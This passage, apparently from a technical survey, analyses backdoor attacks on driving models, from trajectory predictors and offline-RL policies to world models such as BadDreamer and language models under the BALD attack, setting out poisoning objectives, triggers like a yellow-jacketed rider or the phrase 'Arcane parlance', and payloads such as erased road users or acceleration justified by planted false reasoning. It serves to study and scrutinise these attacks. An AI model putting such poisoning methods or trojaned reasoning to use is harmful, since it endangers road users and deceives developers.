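| LaPred | nuScenes | 1.22 m | 1.47 m | 2.98 m | 77% |
| PGP | nuScenes | 0.94 m | 1.06 m | 2.67 m | 74% |
| HiVT | Argoverse | 0.66 m | 0.75 m | 3.67 m | 91% |
| TNT | Argoverse | 0.95 m | 1.14 m | 3.61 m | 91% |
| MMTransformer | Argoverse | 0.70 m | 1.49 m | 3.05 m | 80% |
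| LaneGCN | Argoverse | 0.71 m | 1.12 m | 2.92 m | 89% |

The trigger clearly disrupts all six predictors, but the ASR does not measure whether they predict the attacker's chosen turn. A prediction that puts the car slightly too far along its own lane also counts as a successful attack if the extra error exceeds a metre. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues describe the attack as unnoticeable, which fits HiVT and PGP better than MMTransformer, whose error without the trigger more than doubled. A developer who compared that model's accuracy with the published figure would have good reason to investigate.

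All six predictors generate trajectories from an input, so they are conditional generative models in the broad sense. LaneGCN and HiVT produce a fixed number of paths and a probability for each. Two other victims, Trajectron++ and AgentFormer, are also generative in the narrower sense, because they draw random hidden values and turn each draw into a different future trajectory. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues found the attack similarly effective on these two, even though they take the map as an image and the substitute model took it as a set of points.

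The attack still worked when the attackers could see only half of the training data, although the ASR on HiVT fell from 91% to 86%. The effects of a higher poisoning rate and of extra attacking vehicles are uncertain because the published tables appear to contain an error. For all four Argoverse models, the success rates for one, two, three and four attacking vehicles are identical, to two decimal places, to those for poisoning rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. Two separate experiments would almost never produce the same 16 numbers, so at least one set is probably a copying mistake.

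### Several cars acting together

A false prediction can harm the car only through the planner, which neither experiment included. Chen, Feng and colleagues instead attacked agents that control the steering and throttle directly, and tested them closed-loop in the driving simulator MetaDrive. Their paper, *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, was released in September 2025 and appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

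Most of the five attacked models are driving policies trained by offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded drives and the reward attached to each action, rather than generative models. The main one, CoptiDICE, maps the current state of the car and its surroundings to a control command. BCQ and CDT are partial exceptions, because BCQ contains a small generative network that proposes actions, and CDT, a variant of the decision transformer, generates actions as part of a sequence. The simulator gives the agents a list of 259 numbers describing the car's motion, its route and the distances to nearby objects, rather than raw sensor data.

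The trigger is the coordinated movement of two cars, for example when they pass the victim on both sides at once. Chen and colleagues describe such movements in temporal logic, a notation for conditions that have to hold at certain times. Suppose that car A should reach a square L ahead and to the left of the victim, and car B a square R ahead and to the right, both between four and six seconds from the start. The formula is:

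F[4,6] (A in L) ∧ F[4,6] (B in R)

F means "eventually" and ∧ means "and", so each car must be in its square at some moment between the fourth and sixth seconds. A could arrive at four seconds and B at six, so an attacker who wants the cars to pass together needs a short window. The operator G means "always" and can require a car to stay inside or outside an area for the whole period.

Software turns the formula into a score that is positive when the cars satisfy it. If A is 0.3 m inside its square but B stops 2 m short, the score is −2, the lower of the two cars' values. The attackers simulate cars that follow simple driving rules, and randomly change their starting positions and speeds until the score is positive. They then add the successful runs to the training data, replace the victim's recorded action with a sudden left turn or sudden braking, and attach a reward that encourages it.

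Paths with a score of −15 or lower serve as negative examples, in which the victim continues to drive correctly. They have the same purpose as the unchanged red lights in the work of Ding and colleagues. In the published results, movements that only resembled the trigger, such as a single passing car, caused the agent to fail in 78% to 100% of drives when training left out these examples, compared with at most 13% when it included them.

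The table shows how often CoptiDICE failed to reach its destination when the payload was a left turn and the poisoning rate was 10%. Each cell gives the failure rate without the trigger, then with it. The unpoisoned agent failed in 0%, 23% and 18% of drives on the easy, medium and hard maps.

| Trigger | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars pass together | 0% / 100% | 15% / 100% | 33% / 100% |
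| One car passes while another overtakes | 0% / 100% | 21% / 89% | 29% / 100% |
| One car brakes while another overtakes | 0% / 90% | 34% / 73% | 21% / 56% |

Chen and colleagues did not report how the unpoisoned agent handles the same manoeuvres, so the manoeuvres themselves might have caused some of the crashes. The low failure rate in near misses suggests that they were not the main cause. Each figure comes from 100 drives, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

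The attack was weaker on some other agents. CDT, the closest of the five to a generative sequence model, failed in 65% to 73% of triggered drives, compared with 15% to 34% without the trigger. On the hard maps, an agent that only imitated the recorded drives failed in 31% of triggered drives and 35% of untriggered ones. The attack did not raise its failure rate on those maps, although Chen and colleagues call the attack successful on this type of agent.

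### Models that generate sequences of actions

*TrojanTO* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, June 2025) focuses on attacking sequence models like CDT. A Decision Transformer takes a short history of states and actions, plus the reward it should still collect, and generates the next action. The attack also covers two related designs.

The attacker does not poison the original dataset but modifies a finished model, like someone who alters a published checkpoint. If π is the original model, π̃ the trojaned one, s the current state, δ the trigger and a† the payload, the attacker minimises:

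‖π̃(s + δ) − a†‖ + λ × ‖π̃(s) − π(s)‖

The first term makes the model produce the payload when the trigger is present. The second keeps the model's other actions close to those of the original model, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The attack alternates between improving the trigger and updating the model, so that each adapts to the other.

None of the six tasks in the paper by Dai and colleagues involves driving. In three, simulated bodies run or hop, and the others involve a four-legged robot in a maze, a robot arm in a kitchen and a robot hand turning a pen. The paper discusses driving only in hypothetical examples, such as an abrupt turn at a crowded junction.

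Across the three designs and six tasks, the attack reached an average ASR of 72% and preserved 91% of ordinary performance. It used only ten recorded runs, about 0.3% of the average dataset. An attack counted as successful only if every part of the generated action was close to the payload at the triggered step. Success rates varied widely. The Decision Transformer produced the payload in every attempt in one running task but in only 30% of attempts in the maze.

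Changing the rewards had almost no effect, because these models learn to reproduce recorded actions rather than find the ones with the highest reward. An earlier method that poisons the dataset reached an average ASR of only 37%, even with 10% of the data altered. The weak effect of reward changes may help explain why CDT resisted the multi-car attack better than CoptiDICE, though Chen and colleagues suspect the cause is randomness in how CDT chooses actions.

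### Performing the triggers in traffic

No experiment used a real car, so the difficulty of each manoeuvre can only be judged from its description. In Messaoud and colleagues' braking trigger, the attacker's car stops in two seconds whatever its speed. This requires a deceleration of 5 m/s² from 36 km/h and about 7 m/s² from 50 km/h, which is an emergency stop and dangerous with traffic behind. The attacker also has to be about 25 m from the target and in view of the self-driving car's sensors. If the target is directly ahead of the self-driving car, the self-driving car may already be where the attacker needs to be. Messaoud and colleagues note that an attacker could record a gentler manoeuvre and use it in training instead, but they did not test one.

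They also warn that an ordinary car can activate a position-only trigger by chance. Adding braking to the trigger should make this rarer, but they did not measure how often it would happen. Cars in city traffic often slow down 25 m behind another car, so if the model gives little weight to how hard the car brakes, ordinary driving could quickly expose the trojan.

The path in Pourkeshavarz and colleagues' attack is physically possible but probably harder to reproduce. An optimiser calculates it from one car's recorded positions, and a human driver would have to follow its small deviations without knowing exactly how the victim's sensors will track them. They did not test how far the driver could stray from the path before the trigger failed, or count how often similar paths occur in traffic.

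Passing a car on both sides at once takes two drivers and a free lane on each side, but no unusual driving skill. The timing matters more than the speed. Chen and colleagues found that a trigger designed for 60 mph worked between 25 and 80 mph, and they could not restrict it to one speed even with extra negative examples. The wide range helps the attacker, but it also makes ordinary traffic more likely to activate the trojan.

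Chen and colleagues searched for the three movements in NGSIM, a set of vehicle paths recorded on American roads in 2005 and 2006. Two cars passing together made up 0.130% of passing events, and the other two patterns made up 0.100% and 0.065%. These figures are approximate, because the researchers used the same total for all three patterns and their search rules only resemble the movements used to train the agent. At the 0.130% rate, a fleet with 10,000 passing events a day would meet the trigger about 13 times daily. A single driver would rarely meet it, but a company that investigates every unexplained left turn would soon have several cases to compare.

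A trigger that uses one passing car is much easier to arrange than one that uses two, and in the simulator it caused CoptiDICE to fail in every triggered drive. But any other car that passed the victim would also activate the trojan, so Chen and colleagues preferred the two-car trigger.

No manoeuvre is known to activate the trojan of Dai and colleagues. In their experiments, the attacker adds chosen values directly to three of the numbers that describe the robot's state. The attack's success depends heavily on which three are chosen. In one running task, the ASR was 92% with one set and zero with another. Random errors of up to 10% in the trigger lowered the ASR from 98% to 78% in the most sensitive of three tasks, so the values need not be exact. To use the trigger on a road, an attacker would need to find a manoeuvre that produces the right values through the car's sensors, or gain access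 to the software that passes the state to the model.

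## World models that predict a false future

A poisoned trajectory predictor can put another vehicle in the wrong place, but the planner still has a record of that vehicle. A world model forecasts the whole scene, so an attacker can try to remove a road user from the predicted future. BadDreamer, the attack that Shuai and colleagues published in June 2026, removes an oncoming delivery rider from the forecast. Related attacks in video games and on simulated robots target controllers that learn inside a world model or use one to compare possible actions. BadDreamer was not tested on either kind of controller.

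### From camera video to a planned path

BadDreamer targets two open models from valeo.ai, the research lab of the car-parts supplier Valeo. In *VaViM and VaVAM*, Bartoccioni, Ramzi and colleagues (2025) asked whether learning to predict driving video also teaches a network something useful for driving. VaViM, the video model, converts each camera frame into a grid of tokens, where each token is the number of the closest match in a learned list of visual patterns. A GPT-2-style network then predicts each token from all the tokens before it, as a language model predicts words. It was trained mostly on a collection of more than 1,700 hours of driving video, which needed no human labels.

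VaVAM adds a smaller network, the action expert, which generates the car's path as six points at half-second intervals. It receives a route command, such as "turn left", and VaViM's internal features for up to eight recent frames, which are the numbers VaViM computes on the way to its prediction. It does not receive a finished video of the future. If VaViM is going to draw an approaching rider closer in the next frame, the features have to contain information about him, which the action expert can use to avoid him.

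### How the model learns to erase a rider

Each example in the attack consists of eight front-camera frames from nuScenes, four as context and four as the future that VaViM has to predict. Shuai and colleagues insert a delivery rider with a yellow jacket and helmet into the four context frames. They adjust his size and position from frame to frame so that he appears to approach, and match his appearance to sun, cloud, rain or darkness. They leave the future frames as the camera recorded them, without the rider.

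The attackers therefore don't have to fake a future, and half of each poisoned clip is unedited. Ding and colleagues changed the colour of a light between the two pictures in a pair. BadDreamer instead pairs a past with a future, and a person who appears in one is missing from the other.

VaViM learns from these clips through its ordinary training objective. If q₁, q₂ and so on are the tokens of a clip in order, training minimises:

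loss = −Σ log P(qᵢ | q₁, …, qᵢ₋₁), summed over the tokens of the future frames

Each token adds −log P to the loss, where P is the probability that the model gives to the token that comes next. Suppose the model predicts that the rider will come closer, and gives a 10% probability to the road-surface token that the altered clip contains at that spot. This token adds −log 0.10, or about 2.30, to the loss. At a probability of 90%, it would add about 0.11. Training therefore shifts probability from the rider to the road whenever the context contains him. Training on the unaltered clips has the opposite effect for other road users, because a real cyclist usually remains in view for the next few frames, and the loss rises if the model leaves him out.

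Over the whole training set, this amounts to a weighted mixture of two tasks:

total loss = α × L_clean + (1 − α) × L_trojan

L_clean is the loss on ordinary clips, L_trojan is the loss on altered clips, and α is the share of ordinary clips, which is 0.95 at a poisoning rate of 5%. Jiang and colleagues had to write a second objective for their image trojan and balance it against the first. In BadDreamer, the attacker sets the balance by choosing how many clips to alter, so the attack doesn't require access to the training code.

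### Why an action expert with clean labels fails

After fine-tuning VaViM on the mixed clips, the developer freezes it and trains the action expert on genuine recorded paths. The training method, flow matching, is a close relative of diffusion. It mixes each recorded path A with random noise ε, in a proportion τ between 0 and 1:

A_τ = (1 − τ) × ε + τ × A

The action expert v learns to predict the direction from the noise to the recorded path:

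loss = ‖v(A_τ, H, c) − (A − ε)‖²

H stands for VaViM's features and c for the route command. To plan a path, the trained expert starts from pure noise and moves it step by step in the predicted direction.

The labels are correct because each path is the one a human driver took in that scene. But the expert receives information about the scene only through H. It learns to continue when the features indicate an empty road and to slow down or steer away when they indicate a cyclist ahead. When the yellow rider is in view, the poisoned VaViM produces features that resemble those of an empty road, so the expert generates a path suited to an empty road. More training on clean paths is unlikely to correct this if none of the clips contains the trigger.

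### Results with 5% of the clips altered

The strict version of the test puts the rider in all four context frames. Erasure counts as successful if he is absent from all four predicted frames. An action counts as unsafe if the right response was to slow down, yield, stop or brake and VaVAM instead continued or accelerated. Shuai and colleagues also report how often both happened on the same sample. Dividing that rate by the erasure rate shows how often VaVAM acted unsafely once the rider had disappeared:

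P(unsafe | erased) = P(both) / P(erased)

This rate is 93.2% (86.2/92.5) for the model with 5% poisoning and 66.5% (12.5/18.8) for the clean model, which had the same fine-tuning without altered clips. The last two columns of the table list rates derived this way for samples with and without erasure.

| Model | Rider erased | Unsafe action | Both | Unsafe if erased | Unsafe if not erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
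| Clean | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% | 66.5% | 6% |
| 2.5% poisoned | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% | 81.2% | 100% |
| 5% poisoned | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% | 93.2% | 55% |

The trojaned model erased the rider in more than nine in ten samples, compared with about one in five for the clean model. The clean model also tended to drive on when it lost the rider through an ordinary error, which supports the idea that false predictions and unsafe paths occur together.

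The last column suggests that the rider's disappearance from the predicted video is not the only cause of the unsafe actions. When the rider stayed visible, the clean model rarely acted unsafely, but VaVAM drove on in every such sample at 2.5% poisoning and in about half of them at 5%. The likely reason is that VaVAM uses VaViM's features rather than its video, and the poisoning may have altered those features enough to mislead the action expert even where VaViM still drew some of the rider. The scoring may also contribute, because a rider who is missing from three predicted frames but visible in the fourth counts as not erased. These rates rest on few samples, but they suggest that a developer who inspected only the predicted video would miss some of the danger.

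Ordinary performance did not get worse. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far generated images are from real ones, improved from 29.5 in the clean model to 22.8 in the 5% model. The error of the best of ten predicted paths also fell, from 37.2 to 33.8 (units not stated). Altered clips should not improve a model, so chance or differences between the training runs probably explain the gain.

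A looser test included samples where the rider appears in only some of the context frames, for example when he emerges from behind a van. The 5% model erased him in 78.4% of cases, acted unsafely in 75.3%, and did both in 64.8%. The clean model's rates were 11.3%, 8.7% and 5.7%. The trojan therefore often activates when the rider is visible only briefly, though less reliably than when he is visible throughout.

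### Problems with the test

Shuai and colleagues do not state how many samples they used to calculate these percentages. Their appendix lists 28 attack-validation windows, each an eight-frame clip, for the 5% model. But 28 windows cannot produce a rate of 92.5%, since 25 successes would be 89.3% and 26 would be 92.9%. The clean model's 12.5% would require 3.5 of 28 windows.

A test set of 80 fits much better, because eight of the nine strict rates match a whole number of samples out of 80, including 74/80 for 92.5% and 10/80 for 12.5%. The exception is 90.3%, which falls between 72/80 (90.0%) and 73/80 (91.3%). With 80 independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for erasure would run from about 85% to 97% for the 5% model and from 12% to 29% for the clean one, a gap that chance could not explain.

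The source of 80 samples is less clear. If some were poisoned training windows, the test partly measured how well VaViM remembered clips it had trained on. The samples may also be less varied than 80 separate clips would be. The attackers edited 1,500 frames, or 375 groups of four, but obtained 2,613 training windows from them, about seven per group. Moving an eight-frame window along a recording one frame at a time, and keeping every position whose context includes an edited frame, would produce seven windows per group. Only one of the seven has the rider in all four context frames. If the 28 validation windows were made the same way, they show only four inserted riders, and only four of the windows meet the strict condition.

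The poisoning rate is also slightly uncertain. The 1,707 poisoned windows in each pass through the data are 5% of the combined training and validation records, or 6.1% of the 28,130 training records alone.

The trojan also responds to the wrong road users. A rider in blue disappeared in 34.2% of cases, and in 24.6% of cases VaVAM also acted unsafely. For a yellow bicycle, the rates were 39.9% and 31.4%. Ordinary tests with cyclists might therefore expose the fault, but how easily depends on how often a clean model makes the same errors. Shuai and colleagues did not measure this for these two controls. If the clean model fails with a blue rider as often as it does with a yellow one (12.5%), a developer would need roughly 160 tests of each model to reliably distinguish that rate from the trojaned model's 24.6%. A system fit for the road would have to fail far less often than 12.5%, so far fewer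 tests would be needed to detect the trojan's errors.

The false activations may have occurred partly because the training set had no purpose-made negative examples, such as an inserted blue rider who remains in the future frames. Chen and colleagues found that such near misses made a large difference to their two-car trigger. VaViM may also have learned to respond partly to traces of image editing, since both the yellow and blue riders were edited in. The experiments did not include recordings of real delivery riders in yellow, which would show how much of the effect depends on the rider himself.

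In practice, the researchers counted a path as unsafe if its last point lay at least 1.0 ahead of the car, but gave no unit. If the unit is metres, a car braking hard from 20 km/h would travel about 3 m and still count as unsafe. The clean model's example response in the paper is a swerve to the left, which also carries the car forward. Either the test scenes involved very slow cars or the threshold means something else.

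Finally, the test was open-loop, meaning that VaVAM predicted a path from fixed frames and no simulated car followed it. In a closed-loop test, the rider would grow larger as the car approached, and VaVAM would plan again at each step. It might recover in time to brake, or the rider's continued presence might keep the trojan active until the collision. Bartoccioni and colleagues warn that open-loop scores are only loosely related to actual driving, and they tested VaVAM closed-loop in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that renders realistic camera views of dangerous encounters. Shuai and colleagues could have tested the trojan in the same simulator, but they acknowledge that they did not measure closed-loop collisions and used only one pipeline, one trigger and one camera. In a car with lidar or a separate object detector, another component might still detect the rider.

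### Policies that learn from imagined states

VaVAM learned from recordings of human drivers. A driving policy can also train inside a world model, which predicts the result of each action the policy tries. The openpilot release notes describe this kind of training. A trojan in the world model could shape the policy as it trains, although the experiments on this kind of attack used simulated bodies and robots, not cars.

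*When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on DreamerV3, a general system for learning control. In DreamerV3's world model, an encoder compresses each camera image into a latent state, a list of numbers that describes the situation, and a dynamics model predicts how that state changes after an action. The actor, the network that chooses actions, trains on these predicted states. The world model predicts where the actor's choices lead over several steps, a reward network scores the results, and training makes actions with high scores more likely.

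The attacker publishes a poisoned world model and has no influence afterwards. The victim trains a new actor and reward network on clean data, without encountering the trigger. The attacker cannot write a rule into the actor because it does not exist yet, so the world model has to steer the victim's training toward the action the attacker chose.

The attack starts from an anchor, z*, which is the average of many ordinary latent states. The actor will therefore meet similar states in practice. Around the anchor, the attacker changes the predicted consequences of actions. The chosen action, a*, leaves the state where it is, while any other action leads to a "trap" state, z_trap. If e is the encoder, f the dynamics model and T(o) an image o with the trigger added, the three main terms are:

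L_encoder = ‖e(T(o)) − z*‖²

L_loop = Σ ‖fᵏ(z*, a*) − z*‖², over k repetitions of a*

L_trap = average of ‖f(z*, a) − z_trap‖², over actions a other than a*

The first term sends every triggered image to the anchor. The second makes the chosen action, a*, safe there, and the third lowers the predicted rewards of the other actions if the victim's reward network gives the trap a low score. A fourth term prevents escape from the trap. The actor's training then favours a* near the anchor because it leads to higher predicted rewards.

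The table shows the average scores on four tasks with simulated walking and running bodies. The trigger is a red patch in the camera image. The last column gives the number of joints that moved almost exactly as the attacker intended.

| Task | Clean world model, no trigger | Poisoned world model, no trigger | Poisoned world model, with trigger | Joints controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 958 | 961 | 42 | 6 of 6 |
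| Cheetah, running | 874 | 861 | 1 | 6 of 6 |
| Quadruped, walking | 697 | 519 | 209 | 8 of 12 |
| Walker, running | 491 | 445 | 40 | 4 of 6 |

The patch alone does not explain these drops in score. With a clean world model, the walker scored 940 with or without the patch, and the cheetah's score fell only from 887 to 875. The attack also lowered the quadruped's ordinary score by a quarter, which a careful victim could notice.

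In the last row, the attacker had prepared the world model for walking, but the victim trained the body to run. The trigger still ruined the performance, but two joints moved opposite to the intended direction. An attacker who does not know what task the victim will train may therefore be able to cause a failure but not choose which one.

On checks of image reconstruction and short-term prediction, three of four poisoned world models fell within the range of seven clean ones. The fourth was clearly outside it, but an attacker could discard such a model and publish one that passes.

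The attack also depends on which parts of the world model remain in use. When Riaño and colleagues left out the encoder term, the trigger had almost no effect, and the walker scored 942 with the patch in view. A driving company might use a world model only as a simulator and give the policy in the car its own image-processing layers. Without the world model's encoder, nothing in the car would map the trigger to the anchor, so this version of the attack should fail.

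### An actor that has already finished training

*TrojanWorld* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who has both the world model and the trained actor. The attacker leaves the actor unchanged and alters only the states it receives. As in BadDreamer, a clean decision module responds to a false description of the scene, but the payload is a specific action rather than a missing object.

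To find the right alteration, the attackers pass a triggered image through the world model and the frozen actor, and measure the squared distance between the resulting action and the target. They trace this error back through the actor and adjust only the world model. The complete objective is:

total loss = L_world + L_normal + λ₁ × L_target + λ₂ × L_after

L_world is the ordinary training loss. L_normal keeps the actor's untriggered actions close to those of the original system, L_target trains the actor to take the target action while the trigger is visible, and L_after trains it to continue that action after the trigger disappears. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ were 1 and 0.5.

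The trigger is a magenta sphere that the simulator places in the scene and that has no physical effect. It reaches the agent through the simulated camera, so the attacker does not have to edit the image afterwards. In the main tests, it was visible for 16% of each episode, starting at the episode's halfway point.

Huang and colleagues tested DreamerV3 and a variant, R2-Dreamer, on four sets of simulated control tasks, including opening a drawer and pushing a button. They measured the distance between the agent's action and the target action, where zero is a perfect match. With the sphere in view, the distance averaged 0.03 to 0.32 for the poisoned systems and 0.91 to 1.19 for the unpoisoned ones. The poisoned systems' task performance fell by 45% to 90% when the sphere was visible, but stayed at 98.8% or more of the original when it was absent.

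The distances are more informative than the task results, because each condition had only ten episodes. On one collection, the unpoisoned R2-Dreamer's success rate fell by 25% when the sphere appeared, although the sphere could not touch anything. Much of that fall was probably due to chance.

### Choosing among imagined trajectories

A controller can also work without an actor, or use one only to suggest actions. At each step, a planner predicts the results of many possible action sequences, scores them and carries out the first part of the best one. To change the action, an attacker has to change how the sequences rank, especially near the top.

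Suppose a car approaches a crossing and its planner considers five options. The scores in this table are invented, and a higher score is better. The third column shows the normal scores, the fourth shows the scores when a trigger lowers all five by 2 points, and the fifth shows them when it lowers only the two highest.

| Option | Acceleration | Normal score | All scores lowered | Top two lowered |
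|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | −6 m/s² | 8.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Firm braking | −4 m/s² | 7.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Constant speed | 0 m/s² | 6.5 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Light braking | −1 m/s² | 6.2 | 4.2 | 6.2 |
| Speeding up | +2 m/s² | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Normally, the planner chooses hard braking. Lowering all the scores makes the model's predictions much less accurate but leaves the choice the same. Lowering only the top two changes the scores less in total but makes the planner choose constant speed. Swapping the two lowest scores would not affect the choice.

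Many planners repeat this process. The cross-entropy method keeps the best options (the elites) and samples new ones around their average. If it keeps two, their average acceleration is normally −5 m/s². When the top two scores are lowered, the elites become constant speed and light braking, which average −0.5 m/s², so the next round contains few options with hard braking. A trojan that erases a rider could have a similar effect, because removing the predicted collision would raise the score for constant speed.

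Duan, Zhang and Luo (2026), in *TRAP*, tested how sensitive such systems are to changes in ranking. They calculated a visual patch that misleads a finished model. They call this a backdoor attack, but the patch is not a trojan because, like a printed command, it works on a model whose training data and weights are untouched. However, a trojan could exploit the same weakness.

For each imagined trajectory, they compare the score with the patch and without it:

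ΔJ = J_patch − J_clean

The attacker adjusts the patch to make ΔJ, the change in score, negative where the clean scores are highest. Two further loss terms penalise changes in the wrong direction and reductions larger than necessary. The patch covers a small part of the image, and calculating it requires full access to the model.

The patch reduced the score of TD-MPC2, which plans by comparing trajectories, by 92% to 99.8% in three tasks with simulated bodies. A random patch reduced the score by 2% in walking, 9% in running and 51% in hopping. The attack lost almost all its effect when the researchers stopped concentrating it on the highest scores.

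The results for DreamerV3 are harder to attribute to ranking, because its trained actor produces an action directly and does not compare trajectories at run time. The patch reduced its scores by 10% to 70% on four simulated bodies and in Crafter, a survival game. In four Atari games, the patch reduced scores by at least 93%, but a random patch reduced them by at least 90%, so those games provide little evidence for the method. The published ASR counts any episode with a lower score than normal as a success, so random patches that caused no average loss still reached 44% to 50% on several tasks, about what chance would produce.

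A trojan can build the false ranking into the world model itself. For TD-MPC2, Huang and colleagues compared the target action with its strongest rivals under the trigger, and penalised the model unless the target led by a set margin:

penalty = max(0, margin + score of rival − score of target)

If the target in the crossing example is constant speed and the margin is 0.5, the penalty for hard braking is 0.5 + 8.0 − 6.5 = 2.0. Training reduces this penalty by lowering the score for hard braking (8.0), raising the score for constant speed (6.5), or both. The two sequences differ only in their first action because the planner carries out only that action before it plans again.

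The poisoned TD-MPC2 came close to the target action in pushing tasks, with an average distance of 0.09, but was farther from it in the other two collections, at 0.22 and 0.42. Task performance fell modestly in two of the three collections, by 6% and 18%, and by 45% in the other.

Riaño and colleagues attacked another planner, LeWorldModel, which uses the cross-entropy method. The planner's hard cut-off between the best-scoring candidate plans and the rest prevents ordinary gradient training, so the attackers replaced it with gradual weights while training the trojan. They ran this approximate planner for several rounds and trained the world model until the first action of the resulting plan pointed in the target direction. Without this part of the objective, the attack lost almost all control over the action.

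In four simulated tasks, the trigger reduced the success rate from 78% to 11% for a reaching arm, from 87% to 29% for movement between two rooms, from 82% to 1% for pushing an object and from 67% to 25% for handling a cube. Some of this loss came from the trigger patch itself. With a clean world model, the patch still reduced the arm's success from 81% to 52%, though it had little effect on the other tasks. The direction of the actions is clearer evidence of the trojan's effect. On a scale where 1 means exactly the target direction and 0 means no relation to it, the poisoned models averaged between 0.69 and 0.95, and the clean ones about 0.

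The attack still works when the victim changes the planner's settings. Riaño and colleagues varied the number of options from 128 to 512, the number of elites from 10 to 60 and the number of rounds from 5 to 50, and alignment with the target stayed above 0.93 for the arm. Both this team and Huang and colleagues also tried standard repairs, which mostly failed to remove the trojans without damaging ordinary performance.

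### After the trigger disappears

A roadside trigger may be visible for only a few seconds, so it matters whether the payload continues after the car has passed. When Riaño and colleagues showed the patch for 100 steps midway through the reaching task, alignment with the target rose to 0.88 and then fell back to 0.06. The arm then completed its original task in every episode.

Huang and colleagues found the opposite in DreamerV3, because they had trained the model to continue the effect after the trigger disappeared. In one task, the distance from the target action after the sphere had gone was 0.008 with the term L_after in the objective and 0.80 without it. DreamerV3 carries its latent state from one step to the next, so a trace of the trigger can remain in that state after the object has left the image.

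TD-MPC2 has no comparable memory and plans from a short sequence of recent images. Its actions largely returned to normal when the sphere disappeared, even though the attackers had trained it with the same term. In one task, showing the sphere for 16% of the episode reduced the score by 18%, while showing it throughout reduced the score by 99.8%. VaVAM's action expert also works from a limited number of recent frames, so a trojan like BadDreamer would probably stop affecting it soon after the trigger left those frames, although that might be too late with an oncoming rider.

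The trigger's position also matters. When Huang and colleagues moved the sphere by two centimetres in a drawer-opening task, the trigger still worked but less precisely, with the distance from the target action rising from 0.31 to between 0.36 and 0.51, depending on the direction of the move. A moving car's camera would capture a roadside object from a much wider range of distances and angles, so an attacker would need to include many views in the training data, as Shuai and colleagues did with their riders. None of these attacks has been shown to work with a real object in front of a real camera.

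## Language and vision-language models that choose the manoeuvre

In BadDreamer, a false forecast caused a second network to plan an unsafe path. A language model can output the manoeuvre directly, usually with a reason. A trojan in such a model can change "slow down" to "accelerate" and add a justification that reads like the model's ordinary explanations.

### From a scene to a written decision

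Research systems present the scene to the model as either text or camera images. In text-based systems, a simulator or an image-captioning model lists the lanes, nearby vehicles and current speed, and a large language model (LLM) reads the description. Image-based systems use a vision-language model (VLM), in which a vision encoder converts the camera image into numbers, a connector network translates these into a form the language model can process, and the language model writes the answer.

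The language model, like VaViM, predicts each token from those before it, but its tokens are words or parts of words. A false premise early in an answer therefore makes a dangerous decision at the end more likely, so an attacker can plant false reasoning as well as a manoeuvre.

General-purpose models often need fine-tuning before they can do a driving task. *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?* (Jiao, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-3.5 chose the correct lane in 68.8% of the paper's highway cases without fine-tuning and in all of them after it. A developer can also use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a database of past situations at run time and copies the one most like the current situation into the prompt. An attacker can tamper with the fine-tuning examples, the database, or the weights that a developer downloads.

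### A trigger phrase in a lane choice

BALD, an attack by Jiao and colleagues, covers three kinds of trigger: words, driving scenarios, and stored examples that the system retrieves. In each case, the attacker fine-tunes a model for the driving task, plants the trojan and publishes the weights. The attacker can therefore use a high poisoning rate, provided the model still performs well. The researchers attacked GPT-3.5, LLaMA2 with seven billion parameters, and Google's PaLM2, all of which received the scene as text.

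In the highway example, the car has to choose the lane with the longer time to collision, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. In the prompt, the car is in the left lane with 1.2 seconds to collision, and the right lane has 4.2 seconds, so the right lane is the correct choice. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, these times would correspond to gaps of 12 m and 42 m.

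The trigger is the phrase "Arcane parlance", which the attacker inserts beside the left lane's time without changing either number. The trojaned model then reasons in three steps:

1. The car can choose either lane.
2. Under the "Arcane parlance rule", the left lane has the longer time to collision.
3. The car should therefore choose the left lane.

Only the second step is false, but the third follows from it, so the car stays behind a vehicle that it will reach in 1.2 seconds.

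To find the phrase, the attackers asked an LLM for rare wording that would not change an ordinary answer. They tested candidates in the examples inside a prompt, which takes much less computation than retraining, and fine-tuned the target model only after choosing one. Adding the phrase to prompts for models without the trojan did little harm. Accuracy changed by at most 4.8 percentage points on the highway task and 10 points (five of 50 test cases) on descriptions of nuScenes scenes.

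The phrase produced the payload in every test of the three trojaned models, on both driving tasks. A poisoning rate of 7.5% was enough for GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2. BadChain, an earlier attack that puts malicious examples in the prompt without changing the weights, succeeded in only 6% to 48% of cases against the same fine-tuned models.

However, the attacker has to edit the prompt inside the car's software. Someone with that access could instead swap the two times, which would mislead even a model without a trojan. The phrase would have an advantage over swapping the times mainly if another program checked the numbers in the prompt against the sensor readings.

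### A grey bin and a red Mazda

A scenario can trigger the Trojan without the attacker having access to the car. In the nuScenes experiment, the trigger was a grey rubbish bin in the road ahead, and the payload was acceleration. The attackers generated scenes with a bin in the CARLA driving simulator and had GPT-4 describe them. An LLM then changed each decision to acceleration and rewrote the reasoning to fit, for example by arguing that the car should pass the bin quickly to keep traffic moving.

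The attack used 42 examples in which the car accelerated at a grey bin. It also used 21 near misses, with a bin of another colour or a different object, such as a mailbox, in which the car responded normally. The near misses alone did not make the attack work. Without any of the attack's refinements, GPT-3.5 accelerated for 94% of grey bins but also for 96% of near misses. Adding the rewriting and the near misses lowered these rates to 18% and 10%, so the trojan seldom worked.

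The attackers solved this by giving the two kinds of example different openings. Answers about a grey bin first stated that the scene satisfied the "law of gray-trash-bin-in-front", and answers about near misses first stated that it did not. GPT-3.5 then accelerated for 78% of grey bins and 12% of near misses. The opening makes the model check for the trigger before it chooses a manoeuvre, and the later tokens depend on the result.

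The table shows the results for all three models. Accuracy is the share of ordinary scenes in which the model made the correct decision.

| Model and task | ASR | Near misses that activated the trojan | Accuracy, clean fine-tuning | Accuracy, trojaned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
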